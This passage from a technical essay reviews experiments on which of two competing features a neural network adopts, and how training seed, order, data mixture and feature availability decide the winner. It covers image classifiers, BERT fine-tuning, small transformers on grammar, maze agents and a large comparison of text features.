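Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, looked for the same effect in image classifiers. They blurred the training photographs by shrinking them from 32 pixels across to 8 and enlarging them again. After a chosen number of epochs, or passes through the data, they switched to sharp photographs and trained for 160 more. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never matched one trained without blur, and its final error was up to three times as high. When they blurred the photographs for a 40-epoch window at different stages, the network was most sensitive around epoch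 30, and late blur had little or no effect.

Networks recovered fully after training on upside-down photographs or shuffled labels, and replacing the photographs with random noise did less damage than blurring them. This makes sense if the damage comes from competition between patterns. Blur removes fine detail but leaves coarse patterns that still predict the label, so the network can learn them without competition from fine detail, whereas noise contains nothing useful to learn. However, Achille and colleagues measured accuracy, not which patterns the networks relied on.

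Kleinman, Achille and Soatto tested the competition directly in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023). They trained a network with two parallel four-layer pathways, A and B, and paused all learning in B for 150 epochs. When the pause came at the start, A learned every pattern in the data. When it began at epoch 400, A took over only the patterns that the network had not yet learned. A pause that began at epoch 750 had almost no effect. The choice therefore became fixed separately for each pattern as the network learned it, starting with the strongest patterns.

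Pauses of the same length had a larger effect in deeper networks, as the earlier example of a race between chains predicts. Suppose two equal chains start at 0.010, and we pause one for the first tenth of the time they need to take off. The other chain ends up contributing about 70% of the prediction with two layers and 99.9% with three.

In another experiment, Kleinman and colleagues paused B for the first 200 epochs and permanently prevented A from learning one of the patterns. When B resumed, it learned that pattern and no others. B could still learn, but only where A had left an error to reduce.

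Part of the damage in the blur experiments may come from the learning rate, which Achille and colleagues gradually lowered during training. *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (2025) used the same set-up but restarted the learning rate after the deficit, which almost closed the gap. However, Achille and colleagues had also found a critical period with a constant learning rate, though a longer one, so the falling learning rate cannot fully explain the damage.

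### Copying a run partway through training

A branching experiment tests the definition of a fixed choice more directly. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) trained an image classifier for a certain number of steps, made two copies, and finished training each with a different data order and different random changes to the images. They then measured the error along the straight line between the two sets of final weights. If the error rose by less than 2 percentage points, they counted the network as stable from the step at which they copied it.

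Copies made at the start were unstable in all but the smallest network, and halfway between them the error rose to the level of random guessing. On CIFAR-10, two networks became stable after 1.5% and 3% of training. On the harder ImageNet photographs, two others became stable after 16% and 20%. Copies made later also have less time to drift apart, so Frankle and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments with a full-length run after each copy and got the same results.

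*Deep learning versus kernel learning* (2020) reports a similar transition within two to three epochs across several datasets and architectures. The kernel changed more slowly as the outcome settled, so training was moving toward the lazy regime.

Kwok and colleagues found that training was most sensitive even earlier. In their perturbation experiments, changing a single weight already had considerably less effect after only 0.5% of training than at the start. Halfway through, a change had to be about a tenth as large as the initial weights to have any effect. The direction of the change also mattered later in training, so a random change may have no effect even when a well-chosen one would. When they fine-tuned language models, early perturbations also separated the runs more than late ones did.

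The presence or absence of a barrier between two networks does not by itself establish whether they use the same feature. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, tested whether the two are related in BERT models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights with different seeds. For the task of judging whether one sentence implies another, they used models that McCoy and colleagues had already trained. These models fell into two groups, with low barriers within each group and high barriers between them. Here the barriers did match a difference in strategy, as one group tended to treat a sentence as a bag of words while the other used shortcuts that depended on sentence structure.

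Juneja and colleagues also followed models as they were fine-tuned to recognise duplicate questions. Models near the boundary between the groups sometimes drifted into the group that generalised better, while those near the centre of either group became more firmly attached to it. The pitchfork equation predicts this because a run is harder to divert the further it is from the tipping point.

### An ambiguous multiplication table

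Wu and Jaburi designed a task in which two rules fit the training data perfectly and disagree everywhere else. The rules come from group theory. A group is a set of elements with an operation that combines any two of them into a third, and a table can list all the results. One group, $S_4$, consists of the 24 ways to rearrange four objects. The other group also has 24 elements, each of which pairs the position of a two-way switch with one of the 12 rearrangements that need an even number of swaps.

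The researchers matched the elements of the two groups so that at least half of the entries in their tables agreed. They trained small networks on all the entries that agreed and tested them on the rest, which made every test question a conflict case. Each training step used the whole training set, so the seed affected only the initial weights.

Of 10,000 networks, 6.5% learned $S_4$, 0.5% learned the rival group and 93% learned neither. Most of the networks memorised the training entries. Among the networks that learned one of the two groups, about 93% learned $S_4$, just short of the 95% level for a decisive advantage. By the normal formula, an advantage about 12% larger would have reached that level.

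Other pairs of groups gave different results. With $S_5$, the group of all 120 rearrangements of five objects, about 4% of 100 networks learned $S_5$ and 6% learned its rival, which is too few to tell whether either had an advantage. In a third pair, the networks learned only the group in which the order of combining two elements doesn't matter, and in a fourth they learned neither group.

Wu and Jaburi also tried to explain why $S_4$ won more often. Networks that learned it tended to have smaller weights, a lower training loss and a lower local learning coefficient, which is a measure of complexity. These quantities were correlated with one another, so they could not tell from this experiment which mattered.

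To find out when a network settled on a group, the researchers saved its weights at regular intervals during training, slightly perturbed each saved copy at random, and continued training from it. Only perturbations near the start could change the result, which became stable well before the network's test answers showed which group it would learn. Stability does not always increase steadily, however. One network briefly moved towards the rival group around epoch 600 before returning to $S_5$, and it became more sensitive to perturbations at about the same time.

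Once a network had learned either group, its answers stopped changing. Many networks that had learned neither kept changing their answers on the test entries, even though their answers on the training entries were all correct and constant. A flat training loss is therefore poor evidence that a choice is fixed.

### What later data has to overcome

Reversing the choice with new data after it is fixed is harder than influencing it beforehand. For example, suppose B starts with a lead of 0.05 in the pitchfork with $r = 1$ and no noise. The table gives the smallest constant push that makes A win for each starting time, if the push continues to the end of training.

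| Time when the push begins | B's lead by then | Push needed for A to win |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.385 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.385 |

The required push grows almost eightfold, then levels off at the structural threshold. After that, waiting longer makes no difference in this model, provided that the push still acts at full strength. It may not in a real network, because once the winning feature fits the labels, extra examples on which both features agree produce almost no gradient. The new data must therefore include examples that the winning feature gets wrong.

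*Stable but Wrong* (2026) took image classifiers that had learned to rely on a small marker and trained them further on different kinds of data. Before that training, adding the marker to a test image changed the prediction 33.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for classifiers without this shortcut. Training on relevant counterexamples reduced the rate to about 10%, while training on matched images without the marker reduced it only to about 25%. The counterexamples helped more in all five source runs but did not remove the shortcut completely.

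The amount of later data also affects whether the choice becomes fixed. Kleinman and colleagues trained three-layer linear networks to fill in a table of 10,000 numbers generated from ten underlying patterns, then switched them to a table generated from five. When the networks were given 2,000 entries, those that had trained too long on the first table never learned the simpler solution to the second. With 4,000 entries, they learned it however long they had trained on the first. The smaller sample could be fit in many ways, including some that kept the old patterns.

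Networks can also partly lose an established choice when trained on data that favours neither side. Wu and Jaburi trained networks on random samples of the full $S_5$ table, from which they reliably learned that group, then moved them to the ambiguous training set. About 7% partly lost $S_5$ while still answering every training question correctly, and a few of these later recovered it. Of the networks that started with the rival group, 8% partly lost it. Networks that had learned a group from ambiguous data did not lose it in this way, so a solution's stability can depend on how the network reached it.

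### Later data in language models

Studies of training order in language models mostly measure loss or test scores, so they provide only indirect evidence about which feature a network adopts. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, trained models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters on code, mathematics, German or Finnish for the first half of training and mainly on English for the second. These models ended with a higher loss on English than models that had started with English, at every size. Replacing 30% of the training steps with English examples throughout training reduced the gap. But the models that started with English and those given mixed-in examples both saw more English overall, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of order.

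In smaller experiments on images, Harwani and Zheng first trained networks on randomly labelled pictures, then mainly on a normal classification task. Narrow networks ended up less accurate than networks of the same size that had started with the normal task, but wide enough networks recovered almost completely. The wide networks mostly used different neurons for the second task. With enough spare neurons, a network may be able to learn a new feature without first unlearning an old one.

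Two studies found that some data helps more when it comes early. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) reports an average gain of 19% from including reasoning examples in pretraining, which later fine-tuning could not fully reproduce even with more data. *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026) found that training on abstract data improved question answering most when it came before language pretraining, less when it came in the middle, and not at all on average when it came afterwards. These results concern general skills, and they do not show that an earlier choice blocked the later data, because a skill learned early also has longer to influence what the model learns next.

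Other results suggest more flexibility. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared a random data order with three orders based on linguistic difficulty, and the models passed through the same phases in all four. Differences in training stability were smaller in larger models. *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (2024) found that language models readily learn a second language after a first, and tend to forget the first as a result.

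A model can retain an old feature after its behaviour stops showing it. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small transformers on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped producing text that used the missing rules. But when those rules appeared in a prompt, the models could still interpret them and predict what came next. They lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more training. A transformer pretrained on two languages and fine-tuned on one behaved similarly.

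The two kinds of forgetting also depend differently on the learning rate $\eta$. Suppressing the behaviour took time proportional to $1/\eta$, because the updates consistently pushed against it. Erasing the internal representation took time proportional to $1/\eta^2$, because that change came from random drift in the weights. Fine-tuning with a learning rate ten times smaller would therefore take about ten times as long to suppress the old behaviour, but about a hundred times as long to erase the representation behind it.

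## How large an advantage has been decisive in experiments?

In the models above, the predictive advantage a feature needs to win on 95% of seeds ranges from about 0.2%, when a feature's strength averages over a million neurons, to almost 1,200%, when each feature has a single chain whose starting weight varies widely. Only experiments can show where a real network falls in that range.

### Measuring a decisive advantage

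To measure a decisive advantage, an experimenter picks something that strengthens one feature, such as its size in an image, and trains many networks at each of several strengths. Within each group, only the seed differs. Testing every network on conflict cases gives the share of seeds on which the feature wins, and these shares trace out the win-probability curve. The simplest curve to fit is

$$P(a)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{a-a_0}{w}\right),$$

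where $a_0$ is the advantage at which the two features win equally often and $w$ is the width of the transition. The decisive advantage at the 95% level is then $a_0+1.645w$. If a feature wins on 69% of seeds with an advantage of 5% and on 93% of seeds with an advantage of 15%, then $a_0$ is close to zero, $w$ is about 10 percentage points and the decisive advantage is about 17%.

Fitting a curve takes fewer runs, but it relies on the curve keeping its shape where the feature rarely loses. If the feature loses a few runs for reasons unrelated to its advantage, the true curve may level off below 95% while the fitted one continues to 100%. The experimenter therefore also needs many runs at the estimated threshold. If the feature wins all $n$ of them, the 95% lower confidence bound on its win probability is $0.05^{1/n}$.

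| Wins without a loss | Lowest plausible win probability |
|---|---|
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 50 | 94% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 100 | 97% |
| 512 | 99.4% |

A feature that wins ten runs out of ten could still have a true loss rate of one in four. Supporting a 95% win probability takes 59 runs with no losses, 93 with one loss, or 124 with two.

An average score cannot replace a count of how many networks adopted each feature. Suppose ten networks average 0.6 on a scale where 1 means following feature A on every conflict case and −1 means following feature B on every one. All ten may score 0.6, or eight may score 1 and two −1, in which case one network in five adopts B.

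### Trading predictivity for availability

This limits what we can learn from the experiments in which Hermann and colleagues embedded two features, each a hidden number, in a 100-dimensional input. They fixed the predictivity of one, the core feature, at 0.9. The other, the shortcut, was at most equally predictive, but they amplified it up to 64 times as much as the core feature. For each combination they trained ten networks, usually with eight layers, and reported the average result.

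The researchers tested each network on 900 inputs that evenly covered the possible values of the two numbers. They used its answers to calculate its reliance on the shortcut, which ranges from −1 for a network that follows only the core feature to 1 for one that follows only the shortcut. The shortcut bias is this reliance minus that of the best possible classifier for the same data.

A network with a positive bias can still follow the core feature more often than the shortcut. For example, when the shortcut has a predictivity of 0.85, the best classifier's reliance is about −0.67 by the paper's formulas, so a network with a bias of 0.5 would still favor the core feature. When the two features are equally predictive, the best classifier's reliance is zero, so any positive bias means that the shortcut controls more of the decisions.

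With the amplification ratio at 64 and the shortcut's predictivity at 0.85, deeper networks had a larger bias, which fits the earlier result that depth strengthens a lead. Networks without nonlinear activation functions had little bias. For a very wide two-layer ReLU network in the lazy regime, Hermann and colleagues also derived how the two kinds of advantage trade off. If $a_i$ is a feature's amplification and $\rho_i$ its predictivity, the network responds more to whichever feature has the larger value of

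$$a_i\,\Phi^{-1}(\rho_i),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal curve. Against a core feature with a predictivity of 0.9, a shortcut with a predictivity of 0.85 needs about 24% more amplification to draw level. At 0.8 it needs 52% more, and at 0.6 it needs about five times as much.

The formula gives the advantage at which the features tie, $a_0$, but not the range around it in which the seed can decide the outcome, because the kernel of an infinitely wide network is the same for every seed. The derivation also approximates the ReLU kernel with a simpler function and assumes that the examples of each class vary little, so the percentages are rough even for the network it describes.

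In later experiments, Hermann and colleagues used photographs of birds on land or water backgrounds. They made the background less available by enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background, blurring it or adding noise. Each change made the networks rely more on the bird. The team trained at least 500 networks for each kind of change, but they report the networks' accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds, not how many networks followed the background.

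Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, also found that feature preference changes gradually. They drew ten simple features, including shapes, textures and coloured circles, and defined each class by a pair of them. They tested the trained classifiers on images that combined features from different classes. A feature's share of the predictions rose almost linearly with the number of pixels it covered, and fell almost linearly as its colour varied more or as more images of its class lacked it. When the features covered similar numbers of pixels, the classifiers showed no general preference for colour, shape or texture.

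The line could be straight even if each contest between two features switches abruptly, because each point averages over five runs and several rival features. For example, if a circle beats one rival as soon as it covers 100 pixels, another at 150 and a third at 200, its average share rises steadily.

### A hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another, which was enough runs to show how much the seed matters. The runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the new output layer's initial weights and the order of the data. On ordinary sentence pairs, all 100 networks were between 83.6% and 84.8% accurate, and two networks gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average.

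The researchers then tested the networks on sentence pairs that share the same words but where neither sentence implies the other, such as "the pilot thanked the judge" and "the judge thanked the pilot". A network that only checks for shared words gets every such pair wrong, while one that follows the grammar gets them right. Accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%, with a mean of 28% and a standard deviation of 12 points.

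The networks varied much more on some constructions than on others. We can count a network as following the grammar on a construction when it is right on more than half of the pairs. If we assume that accuracy is normally distributed across seeds, we can then estimate how often networks follow the grammar on each construction.

| What makes the pair misleading | Range of accuracy | Mean | Estimated share of seeds on which grammar wins |
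|---|---|---|---|
| Two nouns joined by "and" | 12–72% | 45% | 37% |
| A prepositional phrase | 4–76% | 41% | 31% |
| A relative clause | 9–67% | 33% | 11% |
| Subject and object change places | 0–66% | 19% | 3% |
| A passive verb | 0–4% | 1% | almost none |

With the same training data, word overlap's advantage over grammar ranges from slight to decisive, depending on the type of sentence. For nouns joined by "and", word overlap is only a third of a standard deviation ahead and would need about five times that lead to win on 95% of seeds. When the subject and object are swapped, it wins on more than 95% of seeds.

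These estimates are approximate. The 100 networks fall into the two groups that Juneja and colleagues found, so their scores may be more extreme than a single normal curve predicts.

McCoy and colleagues did not vary the strength of either strategy, so each construction gives only one point on a win-probability curve. They suspected that the networks would have differed even more if BERT's pretraining had also varied. Sellam and colleagues later found that models from different pretraining runs disagreed more often, which supports this.

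### Changing the training mixture

Two studies of English grammar come closer to measuring a curve. In both, small transformers learned to turn statements into questions. One possible rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the other moves the main clause's auxiliary. Both rules give the same question for "the dog will chase the cat that can climb", but for "the dog that can bark will run", only the second produces "will the dog that can bark run?" All the training questions fitted both rules, and the models were tested only on sentences where the rules give different questions.

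The researchers favoured one rule by adding statements that the network only had to copy, while the questions still fit both rules equally well. Statements with a clause between the subject and its verb, such as "the dog that can bark will run", make the network more likely to learn sentence structure, while statements with such clauses only at the end make it more likely to learn the simpler rule.

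Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained 50 networks on each mixture in *Sometimes I am a Tree*. When the mixture had no interrupted statements, none of the 50 learned the structural rule. By the formula above, the structural rule therefore fails on at least 94% of seeds, just short of the 95% level. When most statements favoured one rule, the networks usually adopted it. When 10% of statements favoured the simpler rule and the rest favoured the structural rule, some networks scored 100% on the conflict cases and others scored 0%.

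In the mixed conditions, many networks settled on neither rule. Their accuracy on ordinary questions stayed perfect, but their answers to the conflict cases kept changing during training. All the networks that stabilized had adopted one rule or the other. Testing a network only once can therefore record a winner that would have changed a few thousand steps later, so the experimenter also needs to check that the answers have stopped changing.

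Zhao and colleagues trained 80 networks on each mixture of the same task, for twice as long. As the share of interrupted statements rose to 10%, average accuracy on the conflict cases jumped from near zero to about 80%. The individual networks still formed two groups, one at 0% accuracy and the other between 80% and 100%. Even when all the statements were interrupted, some networks adopted the simpler rule.

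The win probability seems to level off as more of the statements support the structural rule, so changing the mixture alone may never make the advantage decisive. This leveling off does not fit the normal curve, under which a rule that already wins most runs with 10% support should win almost always with 100%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the sentences may have been too similar to one another.

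Qin and colleagues kept the number of interrupted statements fixed and varied how many different sentence structures those statements contained. With fewer than 5 structures, the networks memorised the ones they had seen. With 5 to 20, training was often unstable. With 50 or more, the networks reliably adopted the structural rule.

Even in larger networks, the seed can affect which rule wins. Zhao and colleagues found that when 90% of the statements were interrupted, most three-layer networks scored around 70% on the conflict cases, so they followed neither rule consistently. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, but some followed the other rule and scored 0%.

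Their multiple-choice experiment with a pretrained language model showed a more complete shift from failure to success. When questions made up 5% of the training mixture, nearly all 80 runs of the smaller model failed to answer in the required format. At 10% the runs split into two groups, and above 20% they all succeeded, which puts the chance of success there at 96% or more. Slightly more than doubling the share of questions from the level where runs split was therefore enough to make the outcome reliable. However, this experiment tested whether the model learned a format, not which of two features it adopted when both fit the data.

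### Which colour does the agent follow?

Reinforcement-learning agents, which learn from rewards instead of labelled examples, can also adopt different goals on different seeds. In an experiment by Di Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. When they gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem, apparently following colour rather than shape.

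Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the agent in this test sometimes couldn't see the objects it was meant to choose between. The software shrinks each image before passing it to the agent, which made the line disappear about half of the time and the gem only about a fifth of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore built a smaller maze in which both objects were always visible. This also cut the training time from 40 hours to 40 minutes on a graphics processor.

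The researchers trained 100 agents to reach the yellow line and tested each one in 1,000 mazes. The seed set both the initial weights and the training mazes. Trained agents reached an object in about 4 steps, compared with 96 for an agent that moved at random, so the researchers could tell a different goal from a loss of ability. Because an agent heading for one object stepped on another by accident about 20% of the time, they treated reaching an object first in 80% of the mazes as a full preference.

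The agents' preference depended on the colour of the test line. Most agents chose the yellow gem over a red line. When the line was green, many chose the line and others chose the gem. When it was blue, all 100 preferred the gem, although some had trouble finding their way. The same trained agents were used each time, so the change in the line's colour alone turned a near-tie into a decisive result.

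Part of the explanation is how a computer stores colour. Each image has a red, a green and a blue channel, and yellow is bright in both red and green. An agent can therefore find a yellow line using either channel. If it uses only the green channel, it can detect a green line but not a red one, and the reverse is true if it uses only the red channel.

On a plain black background, yellow is equally bright in the red and green channels, so the two features are about as closely matched as possible. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents on this background, then offered them a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, probably because they used both channels. The textured backgrounds in the first experiment contained unequal amounts of the two colours. The researchers think this made one channel easier to use, since the difference between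 the red-line and green-line results largely disappeared on black.

The choice of channel only partly explains the agents' preferences. An agent's preference between the red and green lines accounted for only 56% of the variation in its preference between a yellow gem and a red line. Another 100 agents learned to reach a red line on a black background, where the line was visible in only one channel. They still split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem, and the researchers could not explain why.

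To look for rarer outcomes, the researchers trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is bright in all three colour channels. Only one, Agent-439, strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining fully capable. One case in 512 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. The researchers also searched 22 measurements per agent for unusual behaviour, so they were likely to find some outlier, but 1,000 test mazes are enough to show that this agent's preference was real. An experiment with only ten agents would have about a 2% chance of including one this rare.

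### A tournament of 37 text features

The Spanish-code example comes from a much larger study by Redwood Research, which compared 37 properties of text, ranging from language, capital letters and the presence of a particular word to formality, sycophancy and lying. The researchers could build training sets for 663 pairs of features. They trained on each pair in both arrangements, such as Spanish code against English prose and Spanish prose against English code, for a total of 1,326 contests. Most experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model with 1.7 billion parameters.

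Each contest produced a margin, the average log-odds in favour of one feature on the conflict cases. The researchers then gave each feature a single number, its strength $s$, so that the margin between features A and B was as close as possible to

$$s_A-s_B.$$

Chess ratings work similarly. Each player has one number, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts the result. If A beats B by 8 and B beats C by 5, then A should beat C by about 13.

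To test the scale, the researchers predicted the result for each pair using strengths fitted to all the other pairs. They named the right winner 92.4% of the time for fine-tuned models and 96.5% for probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity without changing the model. For fine-tuning, the predicted margins explained 74% of the variation in the real ones. If the margins and errors were normally distributed, predictions this accurate would identify only about 83% of the winners. Many of the errors must therefore be in the size of wide margins, where they don't change the predicted winner.

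The strengths correctly predict the winner in 92.4% of the 663 pairs of features, and their predictions are wrong for about 50. This is a share of pairs, not of seeds, so it is not a win probability. A wrong prediction may come from an unusual seed or from an interaction between two particular features, and reversing the arrangement of a pair sometimes changed its winner.

Language and leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits, were among the strongest features. Lying, harmfulness, sycophancy and references to being an AI were among the weakest. The order was similar in larger models and in models from other developers. The fine-tuning results for Qwen3-1.7B had a rank correlation (where 1 means an identical order) of 0.92 with those for Qwen3-8B, 0.87 with OLMo-2-7B, 0.86 with Llama-3.1-8B and 0.82 with Qwen3-32B. Even a correlation of 0.92 allows neighbouring features to swap places,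 so a result that holds across models for two features far apart in strength may not hold for two that are close.

Changing the prompt to a chat format left the winner unchanged in 91 of 100 pairs, and most of the exceptions were near-ties or involved a string of random characters. Fine-tuning on preferences between two responses, instead of on labels, also produced the same winners when the strengths were far apart.

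### What happens near a tie

About 40% of near-tie runs collapsed to a single label, so measuring a win-probability curve requires training more models. At that rate, an experimenter has to train about 98 models to get the 59 with a winner that a 95% claim requires. Collapsed models are easy to detect on ordinary examples, unlike the unstable grammar networks, which answered ordinary questions perfectly and showed their instability only on conflict cases.

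The researchers also tried to help losing features win by making them more intense. For instance, they made every sentence an outrageous falsehood in passages meant to contain lies. They could intensify 33 of the features, and they measured the effect on fine-tuning in 380 pairs.

| Gap between the features | Average shift towards the losing feature, in log-odds |
|---|---|
| Wide | 2.2 |
| Medium | 4.4 |
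| Near-tie | 6.7 |

The extra intensity reversed 58% of the near-ties but did not reverse the decisive contests, whose margins ranged from 10 to 30. Probes shifted by only 0.22 on average and reversed in one of 663 contests.

If an average shift of 6.7 in log-odds reverses just over half of the near-ties, many of them probably had margins of up to about 7. Log-odds of 7 correspond to a probability of 99.9%, so a model can be almost certain of its answer on a conflict case even though a change in the training text would reverse it. High confidence in one trained model is therefore poor evidence that the same feature would win again.

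A margin in log-odds measures the lead at the end of training, not the advantage that produced it. In the pitchfork model, tiny and large advantages produce nearly the same final lead. The margins in this study varied widely and were roughly additive, which looks more like the graded split of a lazy network. But retraining sometimes changed the winner of a near-tie, which does not fit a completely lazy network, so neither model explains all the results.

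The author thinks at least one of the study's conclusions is probably wrong, and also has several specific doubts. The greatest concern is the training text, because language models wrote and checked it and the author only sampled it. Nobody reviewed the code in detail, although an automated reviewer read the work and the author confirmed that the released code reproduced the main numbers.

The correlation between the rankings from probes and fine-tuning fell from 0.87 with an earlier list of 21 features to 0.63 with all 37, because the two methods disagreed mainly about the inserted words, fixed phrases and safety-related behaviours that the longer list added. Several checks on other training methods used only the shorter list, so they may overstate how far the ranking generalises.

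### Why there is no universal threshold

The experiments place the boundary between a near-tie and a decisive advantage on scales that we cannot convert into one another.

| Experiment | What changed the contest | Near-tie | Decisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCoy and colleagues | Type of sentence | Nouns joined by "and" | Passive verbs |
| Qin and colleagues | Share of interrupted statements | 90% | 0%, nearly |
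| Zhao and colleagues, grammar | Share of interrupted statements | 10%, 90% and 100% | Not reached for the structural rule |
| Zhao and colleagues, multiple choice | Share of questions | 10% | Above 20% |
| Ramanauskas and Şimşek | Colour of the test line | Green | Blue |
| Redwood Research | Difference in strength | Up to about 7 | Above about 10 |

The last row is the least direct evidence, because it shows which contests a change in the text could reverse, not how often each feature won across seeds. In the first row and in the maze, the contest changed only at test time. These two experiments show that whether an advantage is decisive depends on the kind of conflict case as well as on the pair of features.

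Even a common scale would not produce a common threshold. In the noisy pitchfork, with $h = ag$, the decisive advantage is

$$a_{95}=1.645\,\frac{r}{g}\sqrt{s^2+\frac{D}{r}}.$$

The initial weights affect $s$, the batch size and learning rate affect $D$, and the network and the data affect $r$ and $g$. Two laboratories can therefore train networks on the same pair of features and correctly find different thresholds.

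A researcher can still measure the threshold for one task and one training procedure. Training sixty seeds at each of seven strengths of the predictive advantage would take 420 runs. On a single graphics processor, those runs would take about 280 hours in the simplified maze and 16,800 hours in the original maze.

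## Can theory predict the winner in a realistic network?

Predicting which feature will usually win takes much less information than predicting how often it will win. In the noisy pitchfork, the win probability is

$$P=\Phi\!\left(\frac{m+h/r}{\sqrt{s^2+D/r}}\right),$$

where $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the starting lead, $h$ is the push from the advantage, $r$ is the rate at which a lead grows, and $D$ is the noise from the order of the data. The likelier winner depends only on whether $m+h/r$ is positive or negative, but the probability also depends on the spread in the denominator. If we expect a feature to win on 95% of seeds and the true spread is 50% larger than we estimated, it will win on only 86%.

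### Measuring the inputs before training

For a network trained from scratch, we can estimate $m$ and $s$ by creating a few hundred untrained copies and running conflict cases through them. For fine-tuning from shared weights, one measurement gives $m$, and $s$ is close to zero. We can estimate $D$ from the learning rate, the batch size and how much the gradient varies between examples.

The other two quantities, $h$ and $r$, are harder to measure because the first training step depends on both. A lead of $x_0$ initially changes at speed $h+rx_0$, so we need to measure the speed at several starting leads to separate $h$ from $r$. If leads of −0.05 and 0.05 change at speeds of 0.05 and 0.15, then $r=1$ and $h=0.1$.

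These early values may not decide which feature the network adopts. In the network with two ReLU neurons, the difference between the neurons began to widen only after both had turned in the same direction and grown. In the three-layer race, weights of 0.011 and 0.010 each contribute about a millionth of the target output at first, so we could learn almost nothing about the lead from conflict cases. A few pilot runs would give better estimates, but then we would not be predicting the outcome before training.

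None of the prediction studies discussed here measures all of these quantities. Most use a single substitute for availability, such as how easily a simple classifier can recover each feature from the network.

### Predicting from how easily a feature can be read

In an early example, Hermann and Lampinen found that trained networks favour whichever of two redundant features was easier to decode before training. This held for both pairs of features and both image classifiers they tested. However, they used the same initial weights throughout, so the results do not show how often another seed would reverse the order. They also judged the winner by how easily they could decode each feature after training, not by the network's answers when the two features conflicted.

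In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) predicted how much evidence a language model needs before it abandons a shortcut. They built 20 pairs of features from English grammar. In one pair, the intended feature was whether the verb agreed with its subject, and the shortcut was sentence length. They measured each feature's extractability by the number of bits needed to send its labels to a receiver who already has the sentences. The receiver retrains a classifier as the labels arrive, so an easily learned feature needs few bits because the classifier soon predicts most of the remaining labels.

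The researchers then added counterexamples, which contained the shortcut without the intended feature. These made up 0% to 50% of the training data, and the threshold was the lowest share at which the model performed almost perfectly. The threshold was lower when the intended feature was more extractable relative to the shortcut, with a rank correlation of −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the intended feature was clearly easier to extract, models adopted it without any counterexamples.

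This method still requires training, because Lovering and colleagues measured extractability by fine-tuning a classifier on each feature separately. They used the two results to predict which feature a model would adopt when both were available, but note that they had not shown that extractability causes the model's choice.

A similar relationship holds in reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) rewarded GPT-2 for writing positive text when a prompt contained the intended feature and negative text otherwise. Across three tasks in which that feature was progressively harder to extract, the share of counterexamples needed to stop the model relying on the shortcut rose from 1% to 5% to 50%. These results exclude runs that failed to learn the basic task.

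More recent language models show an even closer link between readability and later learning. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) replaced the answers to familiar questions with arbitrary labels, such as "crab" for places in Europe and "zebra" for places in Asia, without telling the model the rule. After learning that Paris goes with "crab", a model that used its knowledge of continents would give the same answer for Munich. Across 70 such relations, they measured how well a linear classifier could read the original answers before fine-tuning. Within each of 11 models, this readability had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.92 with accuracy on new examples after fine-tuning. Changing the labels and the fine-tuning seed made almost no difference. The experiment shows when a model can build on a feature, but it did not test which of two competing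 known features a model will adopt.

How strongly a network represents a feature can also be misleading. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to report two unrelated features through separate outputs. The easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four inputs was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in their internal activity. Teaching the hard feature first narrowed this gap but did not close it. In those networks, the gap disappeared when the researchers counted every internal pattern related to the four inputs. A feature can therefore look weak even when the network uses it without error, because the network learned it later or spread it across many patterns.

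### Why a linear probe's winner is predictable

For a linear probe, we can derive the winner. A network's activations are the numbers it computes as it processes an input. Let $\delta_L$ be the average change in activations when a passage changes from English to Spanish, and $\delta_C$ the average change when it changes from prose to code. If the two changes add, the average activations are $\mu+\frac12(\delta_L+\delta_C)$ for Spanish code and $\mu-\frac12(\delta_L+\delta_C)$ for English prose, where $\mu$ is the midpoint between them.

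A probe that separates the classes along the line between their averages uses the direction

$$w=\delta_L+\delta_C.$$

Spanish prose differs from the midpoint by

$$x-\mu=\tfrac12(\delta_L-\delta_C).$$

Its score in favour of language is therefore

$$w\cdot(x-\mu)=\tfrac12\left(\|\delta_L\|^2-\|\delta_C\|^2\right).$$

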